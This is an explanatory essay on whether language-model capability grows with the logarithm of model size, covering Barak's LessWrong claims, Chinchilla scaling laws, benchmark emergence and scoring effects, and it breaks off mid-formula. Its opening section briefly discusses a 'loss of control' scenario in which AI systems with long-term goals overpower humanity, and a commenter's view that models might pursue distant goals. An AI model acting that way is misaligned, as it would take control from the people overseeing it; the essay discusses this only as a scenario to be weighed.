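# Does AI capability grow with the logarithm of model size, and how could a system's power be measured?

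## What exactly was claimed, and what was the objection?

AI developers have improved their systems largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. How much ability the extra size adds is an open question, but people in the field often use the rule of thumb that ability grows with the logarithm of size. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount of ability. Some critics doubt that the relationship is logarithmic, while others doubt that "ability" or "power" has any scale on which such a relationship could appear.

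The rule mostly concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. N is the number of parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a large body of text. D is the number of tokens it trains on. Its loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. One such update is called a gradient step. The training compute, F, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is about 6 × N × D for a standard language model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters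 on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

### The claim and its purpose

In November 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, argued against what they called the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They imagined two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expected the second firm to have little advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-range strategy to help much. They also held that AI training is well suited to tasks with quick, gradable results, and that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals.

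In the comments on the forum LessWrong, Barak, who writes there as boazbarak, asked a critic whether the current way of building AI was not "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". He argued that an AI system's power grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size, N, and that training takes about one gradient step per parameter.

On this argument, a developer who wants a more powerful system must multiply N, because adding a few parameters barely changes its logarithm. With N at 100 billion, Barak's example, the training program has to evaluate the model's behaviour and adjust it 100 billion times. Each evaluation must therefore be quick, like checking a guess at the next token, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each evaluation required a one-hour interaction with the world, 100 billion of them would take more than 11 million years. Many copies practising in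 parallel would shorten the calendar time, but the developer would still have to supply all those hours. Developers will therefore favour training on short, bounded pairs of input and output over long interactions, and training long-horizon goals directly will require a great deal of interaction time.

The essay contains a similar calculation. A worker who reads and hears about ten pages a day takes in some 5,000 tokens, or roughly 2 million a year. At that rate, a trillion training tokens would take about half a million years. (The essay gives 5 million years, which is ten times too high.) The two authors used the comparison to suggest that a model learns many of its fundamental abilities in training and comparatively little "on the job".

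"One gradient step per parameter" has to be read loosely. A single update normally uses a whole batch, which can hold millions of tokens, so a large training run makes far fewer updates than the model has parameters. The claim makes more sense if each "step" means one evaluated prediction. Barak seems to have meant something like this, because in a later comment, from about May 2023, he wrote of "3.6 Trillion gradient steps", which is on the scale of the number of tokens in a training set.

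The argument about the resources needed for training rests on the second half of the claim, that many parameters need many evaluations, which holds however power grows with size. Taken at face value, the logarithm even weakens the argument, because it implies that a developer gives up rather little power by choosing a smaller model for the sake of a long horizon. If a developer cannot run enough long interactions to train 100 billion parameters and settles for 100 million, the system's power, in base-ten logarithms, drops from 11 to 8, a loss of 27 percent. If power grew as the square root of the number of parameters, the same reduction would divide it by about 32.

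One commenter agreed with Barak that the need for so many evaluations is a "headwind" that makes AI worse at complex skills that only a long interaction can test. But the commenter argued that a model trained only on next-token prediction still learns a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods, and that a modest amount of further training might then direct that knowledge at distant goals. On this view, a system could pursue a long-term goal without superhuman skill at long-term tasks.

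### The objection and the reply

The writer of a second reply discussed the word "power" rather than horizons, calling the point "a bit of an unrelated aside". It wasn't clear to the writer that power is logarithmic, or what power means. The question of meaning comes first, because no plot can show power following a logarithm or any other curve until someone says what quantity the word refers to.

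The objector also suggested replacing test scores with a measure called effective population, the number of smaller models needed to do the same work as a larger one. If n models with 2N parameters are as useful as k × n models with N parameters, then doubling model size multiplies the effective population by k. The objector thought that realistic values of k tend to exceed 4 in the cases that people can measure.

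The objector expected most economists to guess that a scientific community's output grows "more like root(N) than log(N)", where N is the number of researchers, not the number of parameters. The objector's other guess connects the two numbers. With k at 4, doubling the parameters is worth having four times as many models. If output grows as the square root of the number of workers, four times as many models produce twice the output. Scientific output would then rise in direct proportion to the parameter count, which is faster than its logarithm or square root. The comment offers no data for either guess, and combining them assumes that models working together behave like a community of human researchers. Still, the result is far from Barak's logarithm, even though both sides were talking about "power".

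Barak answered that he had been thinking of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. He wrote that on most of its plots, a performance measure such as accuracy seems to rise in "some linear or polynomial way in the log of parameters". He added that the pattern changes as scores approach perfection, where the error shrinks as an inverse power of the parameter count, N. If the exponent were one half, a model ten times larger would cut a 10 percent error rate to about 3 percent, and one a hundred times larger would cut it to 1 percent.

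This reply defines "power" as accuracy on a benchmark, but it also loosens the claim from "proportional to the logarithm", which describes one curve, to "linear or polynomial in the logarithm", which describes a whole family. The predictions within that family differ. Between 100 million and 100 billion parameters, the base-ten logarithm rises by 38 percent and its cube rises by a factor of 2.6, though both increases are small compared with the thousandfold increase in size. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100 percent, while a logarithm has no upper limit, so the original claim could hold for accuracy only over a limited range of model sizes.

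The candidate curves diverge quickly once the input grows by large factors. The table compares a logarithm, a square root, a straight line and a sigmoid. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that is flat near its floor and ceiling and steep in the middle. The one in the table starts at a score of 10 percent, and each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine.

| Growth law | Each doubling of the input | Input × 10 | Input × 100 | Input × 1,000 |
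|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (base 10) | adds 0.3 | adds 1 | adds 2 | adds 3 |
| Square root | multiplies output by 1.4 | × 3.2 | × 10 | × 32 |
| Straight line | multiplies output by 2 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| Sigmoid, from a score of 10% | depends on the starting point | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |

The square root and the straight line are both power laws, which means that each doubling of the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With a logarithm, each doubling adds a fixed amount. The sigmoid looks like a logarithm at first, because its first two tenfold steps add 40 percentage points each, but the third adds fewer than 9. A researcher who had tested only the three smaller models would see equal gains and could report logarithmic growth.

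The usual way of plotting such results can also mislead. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the input, so a line with a steady slope may mean that each further gain requires ten times more input. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this point about plots of loss published in 2020 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Because both axes are logarithmic, the underlying power law looks like progress without diminishing returns. In the LessWrong thread, one of the essay's two authors made the same point about BIG-Bench, saying that with the logarithm of size on the horizontal axis "you pay quite a price to achieve improvement".

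### From parameters to resources

Barak's later statements are more cautious about parameters. In 2023 comments posted as boazbarak, he called intelligence in AI a "monotone function" of the computational resources invested in a model, including compute, data and model size. A monotone function never falls as its input rises, so his claim is consistent with logarithmic, square-root or sigmoid growth. He also wrote that more artificial neurons should mean more intelligence within one architecture, but he thought it unfair to compare the parameter counts of language models with those of systems for games or vision.

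The logarithm came up again in February 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed the chief resources as training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. He thanked Barak, who was involved in the earlier dispute, and others for reviewing drafts.

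If developers increase D in proportion to N, power that is logarithmic in either parameters or training compute is also logarithmic in the other, with a different slope. This is because F, at about 6 × N × D, then grows as the square of N, so the logarithm of F is twice the logarithm of N plus a constant. For a power law, switching between the two changes the exponent, so something that grows as the square root of F grows in direct proportion to N. When developers vary N and D separately, two models with equal parameter counts can differ widely in training compute.

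Inference compute is a larger departure from the 2022 version, in which a model's size determines its single level of power. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question without changing N or F. In Altman's version, the same model can therefore have several levels of power, depending on how much computation its operator uses to run it.

Altman defined "intelligence" no more precisely than Barak had at first defined "power". He cited scaling laws, which are fitted equations that predict a model's results from its inputs, and described them as accurate over many orders of magnitude. The best-known scaling laws predict loss, and getting from loss to intelligence takes a further argument. Altman also had a stake in the claim. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* (2025) noted that his post came weeks after OpenAI had unveiled a $500 billion plan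 for data centres.

Altman also described the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential". Let intelligence, I, be the base-ten logarithm of resources, R. If value grew exponentially, say tenfold for each extra unit of I, it would equal 10 to the power I, which is R, so value would rise in proportion to resources. If it grew super-exponentially, it would eventually rise faster than resources. *Three Observations* gives no measurements of value to support the claim, but concludes from it that investors have no reason to stop increasing their spending exponentially in the near future. Whether the post describes AI's power as growing very slowly or ever faster with resources therefore depends on whether "power" means intelligence or its value.

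Researchers can test part of the disagreement between Barak and the objector by checking how loss falls as N and D increase, whether benchmark scores follow the logarithm of size beyond the middle of their range, and what a parameter count still predicts when developers vary data and running time independently. Other parts of the dispute concern what would justify calling a number "power", and whether a curve that is logarithmic in one unit stays logarithmic in another. Testing the objector's own proposals requires evidence other than benchmark plots: how many small models it takes to match a large one, how much more a larger community of researchers discovers, and how much more people get done when they work with a larger model.

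## How does prediction error fall as parameters and training steps increase?

Researchers have more regular data on loss than on any other result of making models larger, so loss is the cleanest test of whether capability grows with the logarithm of model size. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4.

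### The fitted law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers choose to match the results of many training runs.

The first term, E, is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, A/N^α, is the error added by limited size, because a network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor, however long it trains. The third, B/D^β, is the error added by limited training, because the training program makes a finite number of updates from a finite sample of text.

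Because the loss is a sum, shrinking one penalty does not shrink the other. With D fixed, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β. A law in N alone, like the one Barak proposed for power, therefore requires an assumption about D.

The equation has some theoretical motivation, but its constants come entirely from experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems, since different training conditions can produce different slopes.

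### How the estimates changed

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted simpler laws with no floor. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data was plentiful, loss fell as N to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When the model was large enough, loss fell as D to the power −0.095. When they split training compute optimally between model size and data, loss fell as F to the power −0.050.

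The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and found that N and D should instead grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model. A run that stops partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a run whose schedule ends at that point, so the earlier comparison made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller.

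DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute.

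The rule held up better than the equation's published constants, which were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published equation fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. A new fit gave

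L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it had used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another reconstruction, from 115 points in a plot of loss against parameter count. That reconstruction also supports equal growth of N and D, but its uncertainty interval is more than forty times wider than the one DeepMind reported.

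Forecasts far beyond the data are much less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread came from fits that had stopped short of the best match. But in an artificial example, two fits provably within 1 percent of the best match still differed by a factor of about 75.

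### Doubling a 70-billion-parameter model

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected equation gives a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. Adding these to the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of about 1.974.

If N doubles to 140 billion and D stays at 1.4 trillion, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, to 0.064. The loss falls by 0.9 percent to 1.956, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.1 percent. If the developer also doubles D, quadrupling the original compute, the loss falls to 1.940.

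Despite their faults, the original constants give almost the same reduction in loss from doubling N, about 0.018. The original and corrected constants differ more on the effect of data and on E, the floor. Their estimates of E are 0.12 apart, while the corrected equation puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor. Researchers therefore know fairly well how much doubling N reduces the loss, but not how much improvement remains.

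A 0.9 percent reduction in loss is far below the 5 percent that Kaplan and colleagues found for doubling the number of parameters. Much of the difference comes from the size of the models. With unlimited data, the corrected equation gives a reduction of 6.5 percent for doubling a model with 100 million parameters and 3.5 percent for one with a billion. The laws roughly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied, although the two teams used different text and different tokens. At larger sizes the floor makes up most of the loss, so a law without a floor overestimates the benefit of adding parameters.

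The table applies the corrected equation to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Predicted loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.44 | – |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.91 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.18 |

Each drop in loss is a little under half the one before, whereas the drops would all be equal if loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of N. By this measure, the returns to size diminish faster than a logarithm, so Barak's rule overstates them. The last row lies beyond the roughly 16 billion parameters of the largest models used in the fit, but the first three rows show the same pattern.

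### Why a small power looks like a logarithm

The laws of Kaplan and colleagues come much closer to a logarithm because their exponents are so small. Suppose an output grows as the input to the power 0.05. If the input grows a millionfold, the output doubles, since 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. When the input has grown a thousandfold, which is halfway along a logarithmic axis, the output is 1.41 times its starting value. A logarithmic curve through the same two endpoints would give 1.50 there, about 6 percent too high. That is close to the largest error anywhere in the range, and ordinary scatter in the measurements could hide it.

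The mathematical reason is that a power can be written as a series. With an input x and an exponent a,

x^a = 1 + a ln x + (a ln x)²/2 + …

The first two terms are a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm. The later terms stay small as long as a ln x is well below 1. In the example, a ln x reaches 0.35 at the midpoint and 0.69 at the end, so the logarithmic term is larger than all the later terms combined.

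Over the same range, a square root grows from 1 to 1,000 and passes through about 32 at the midpoint, where a logarithmic curve would give about 500. A researcher could easily mistake a power of 0.05 for a logarithm, but could hardly make that mistake with the square root that the objector had in mind.

The two curves eventually separate. After a second millionfold increase, the power law has reached 4 and the logarithm 3, and after a third, 8 and 4. A developer can use either curve to plan a few more doublings, but predicting the very long run requires knowing which is correct, and loss data over a limited range may not be enough to tell.

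### When the text runs out

DeepMind's experiments used each piece of text less than once on average, so the equation treats all D tokens as new. Developers with limited text have to repeat it, and a model usually learns less from a repeated sentence than from a new one. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues counts repeated tokens as a smaller number of new ones and limits how much repetition can add.

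Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a broader equation. With U for the number of unique tokens, D for all the tokens seen, repeats included, and L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The first two parts of h correspond to the penalties for limited size and limited training. The third is a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model is so large compared with its unique data that it memorises examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The fraction h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the loss between E and L₀. In the older equation, the predicted loss grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero.

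Adding parameters lowers the first part of h but raises the third. With a fixed amount of text, there is therefore a best model size, and a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu observed this in small networks that read handwritten digits, where the best size was around 250,000 parameters with 60,000 training images. They also compared their equation with five others on 18 tests of extrapolation, covering images, physics simulations and language, and theirs had the lowest typical error in 16. If their equation is right, loss improves steadily with N only while developers can find new text to match, whereas a logarithm of N keeps rising as N grows.

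### Is there one gradient step per parameter?

The second half of Barak's claim was that training takes about one gradient step per parameter. Chinchilla's published settings imply roughly one step for every 100,000 parameters. The team doubled the batch size from 1.5 million to 3 million tokens midway through training. If "midway" means after half the tokens, the first 700 billion tokens took about 467,000 steps and the second 700 billion took about 233,000, for a total of 700,000. If it means after half the steps, the total is about 620,000, which gives a similar ratio.

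Training Chinchilla for one step per parameter would have taken 70 billion steps. Even with the smaller batch, that would have required about 10¹⁷ tokens, or 75,000 times as many as it was trained on.

Other models depart from the rule in both directions. Gopher used larger batches and fewer tokens, and took about one step for every 4 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues normally trained models for 250,000 steps regardless of size, so their smallest, with 768 parameters, took more than 300 steps per parameter.

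If a "step" instead means one evaluated prediction, Chinchilla took 20 steps per parameter. In compute-optimal training, the number of predictions grows in proportion to N, as Barak's argument requires, but his constant is too low by a factor of 20.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps needed, but with diminishing returns. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Up to a critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Beyond that size, the estimate is already good, so extra tokens help less and less. Training at the critical size takes about twice the smallest possible number of steps and twice the smallest possible amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues put the critical size at 1 to 2 million tokens for their largest models at the end of training. The critical size depended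 on the loss rather than directly on N, and roughly doubled each time the loss fell by 13 percent. Better models can therefore use larger batches, so the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

This limit matters for Barak's argument about long-term goals. If every prediction in Chinchilla's training had required an hour of interaction with the world, and the developer could have run a whole batch at once, the 700,000 sequential steps would still have taken about 80 years. That is far less than the 11 million years in Barak's example, but still impractical. The calculation is only illustrative, because a long interaction can teach a model more than one prediction does, and the critical batch size could be different.

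Developers also choose the number of predictions per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1.7 tokens per parameter for OpenAI's GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla, 143 for Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model needs less computation for every token it reads or writes, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a small model for much longer.

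The corrected equation shows why training a smaller model on more data is attractive. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, takes about 20 percent more compute than training Chinchilla. The equation predicts a loss of 2.02, against 1.97 for Chinchilla, which has about nine times as many parameters. These predictions only illustrate the trade-off, since Llama 3 used different data and lies far outside the range of the fit.

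Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that the datasets used to train large language models have tripled in size each year since 2010, while the parameter counts of AI models have roughly doubled. At those rates, the number of tokens per parameter would rise by about half each year, although the parameter figure covers all AI models, not only language models.

### How bad are the returns?

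In *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord restated the 2020 results to show how much compute greater accuracy requires. He defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and doubling the accuracy takes about a million times more compute. The number of parameters required grows as about the 13th power of accuracy, and the amount of data as about the 11th.

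Ord estimated that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. If accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute, a 70-fold increase raises it by only 24 percent. He also argued that better algorithms, which had been reducing the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, do not change the exponent. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, concluded from similar mathematics that progress can continue at an acceptable cost only if developers keep finding such efficiency gains.

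Ord's measure of accuracy, 1 divided by the loss, includes the unpredictability of text in the model's error. If the lowest possible loss is 1.82, accuracy on this measure can never exceed 0.55. Chinchilla's predicted loss already gives 0.51, so no amount of compute could double its accuracy. Ord noticed that DeepMind's curve bends in this unfavourable direction and took this to mean that the scaling is even worse than a power law.

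The returns look better if one counts only the loss above the floor. Lu shows that when a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, this excess falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants the exponent is −0.18, so halving the excess takes about 49 times more compute. With the original constants it takes about 88 times more. Both are large increases, but far smaller than a millionfold. Choosing between total loss and excess loss is part of the larger question of what makes a number a measure of power.

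A more basic reply to Ord is that small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy to guess or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 percent to 99 percent. The model now gets nearly every calculation right, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.005, about a quarter of the drop the equation gives for doubling Chinchilla's parameters.

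The corrected equation puts the losses of two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, only 1.3 percent apart. But on a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0 percent correctly and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues gave such tests more weight than direct comparisons of prediction error because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the passages used to measure that error.

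Ord accepted that AI's effects in the world may grow much faster with resources than its technical scores do. But the reply also weakens any argument that uses loss to show that capability grows logarithmically. If a new ability can appear with only a tiny fall in loss, researchers cannot tell from a smooth loss curve how fast abilities grow and have to measure them directly.

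## Do benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of size?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually report a model's result as a percentage, and these percentages are the most common evidence of what models can do. Barak based his claim about the logarithm on one collection of benchmarks, BIG-Bench, whose first results came out the same year as his comment.

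### BIG-Bench in 2022

BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, including arithmetic, translation, riddles and chess. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compiled BIG-Bench results for three families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The models in a family differ in size, but one developer trained them all in much the same way. The smallest LaMDA model had 2.1 million parameters and the largest PaLM model had 540 billion, about 250,000 times as many. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens and all the PaLM models on 780 billion, so compute was proportional to the number of parameters within each of these two families. Plotting their scores against either compute or parameters therefore gave nearly the same shape.

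Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, according to how scores changed as models grew.

| Change in score with size | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | general knowledge, unit conversion, questions in Hindi |
| Stayed near chance, then jumped | 67 | unscrambling words, logical deduction, recognising irony |
| Stayed near chance at every size | 45 | sudoku, checkmate in one move, tracking shuffled objects |
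| Other patterns, or too little data | 40 | Persian idioms, spelling bee, movie recommendation |

Of the 67 tasks with a jump, 42 showed it only with the PaLM models. On 27 of the last 40 tasks, models beat chance, but larger ones did no better than smaller ones. On another five, larger models did worse.

By this count, only 28 percent of the tasks rose smoothly, although Barak had described most of the plots as linear or polynomial in the logarithm of N. A polynomial could fit some of the jumps, since a high power of a logarithm stays low for a long time and then climbs, but such a flexible rule predicts very little about the next model. The team also relied on judgement to sort the tasks, because it had no numerical cut-off for "near chance".

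No rule based on parameter count alone could have fitted the GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM families. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while the LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded at 14 tasks on which both the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion) and the largest LaMDA model (137 billion) had failed, although it used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues also looked for a kind of task on which scores were especially likely to jump, and found no clear pattern.

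These results are now mainly of historical interest, and scores have since risen on some of the tasks where they had been flat. The 45 tasks on which no model beat chance included the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on them.

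### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, and if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that in most of these cases the models had improved steadily, but the scoring rules hid the improvement until it was nearly complete.

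Their argument starts from loss. Suppose a correct answer consists of T tokens, and a model's average loss on those tokens falls as a power of its training compute, as A × F^−α. (A and α are constants for this one task, different from those in the loss equation of Hoffmann and colleagues.) Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is then exp(−A·F^−α). If the scoring rule accepts an answer only when all T tokens are right, and if the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

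accuracy ≈ exp(−T·A·F^−α)

Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones. The table shows an example with α equal to one half and compute in multiples of the amount at which the loss per token is 1.

| Training compute | Loss per token | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
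| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The loss shrinks by the same factor in every row. But a researcher who tested only the first and third models on five-token answers would see accuracy jump from almost zero to 61 percent. With 100 test questions, the first model might well get none right and would seem to lack the ability entirely.

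This formula gives an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the curve is steepest where accuracy is about 37 percent. A longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. In the example, a five-token answer takes 25 times as much compute as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy, and a 20-token answer takes 400 times as much.

The same formula accounts for both parts of Barak's description of BIG-Bench. In the middle of the curve, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. With α at one half, for example, two successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy from 10 to 48 and then to 79 percent. Near the top, the error is approximately T·A·F^−α, so it shrinks as an inverse power, as Barak said it does when scores approach perfection. The plots could therefore look logarithmic in the middle even though the underlying law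 contains no logarithm.

### Does scoring explain all the jumps?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to give longer answers appeared suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was gradual. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance.

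"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 percent of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct text exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

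The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if BIG-Bench used those two rules for most of its tasks, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that most of its 39 preferred measures showed no jumps.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. On six tasks with jumps in accuracy, the loss on the correct answers fell at sizes where accuracy was still near chance, as it should if the explanation is right. But on the three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where accuracy jumped. Some tasks also still showed jumps under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

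Later experiments found other jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two sets of exam questions, one of them in Chinese, as training progressed. Performance began to rise sharply once the models' general prediction loss fell below a threshold, whether the researchers measured performance by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score.

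*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training small models on addition repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If chance decides which runs learn a skill, the average score over many runs can rise smoothly with model size even though each run either succeeds or fails.

A mathematical example shows that the scoring method cannot explain every jump in performance. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text in a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers. The problem is artificial, so it does not show that such jumps are common.

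Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in how scores grow, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The scoring explanation works best for arithmetic, where Schaeffer and colleagues saw the errors shrink digit by digit.

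Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but grows steadily under a finer one. The finer measure is more useful for predicting what the next model will do, because it shows improvement before the jump. Pass-or-fail scoring is often the right choice for judging what a model is good for, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run.

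### How a mixture of questions makes a straight line

Most benchmark scores are averages over many questions of different difficulty. Each question has its own S-curve, whose midpoint is the amount of compute at which models start to get it right more often than not. The average of many such curves can be much straighter than any one of them.

Suppose the midpoints are spread evenly over six tenfold steps of compute, a millionfold range. Each tenfold increase then moves about a sixth of the questions from mostly wrong to mostly right, which raises the score by about 17 percentage points. The gains stay equal until no hard questions are left. In general, if the midpoints are spread evenly over a width W in ln F, the average score rises by 1/W for each unit of ln F, whatever the shape of the individual curves, provided that W is much wider than any single curve.

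Under these conditions, the score rises with the logarithm of compute, but only because of the mix of questions. If the questions had been nearly equal in difficulty, the same models' scores would have jumped. If there had been a few easy questions and many hard ones, the line would have curved upward. A straight line on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that ability itself is logarithmic. A better test needs to separate question difficulty from model ability.

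### One capability score from many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because few models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks. To keep enough overlap, the team excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

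They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, H, and that these determine the score:

score = σ(s × (C − H))

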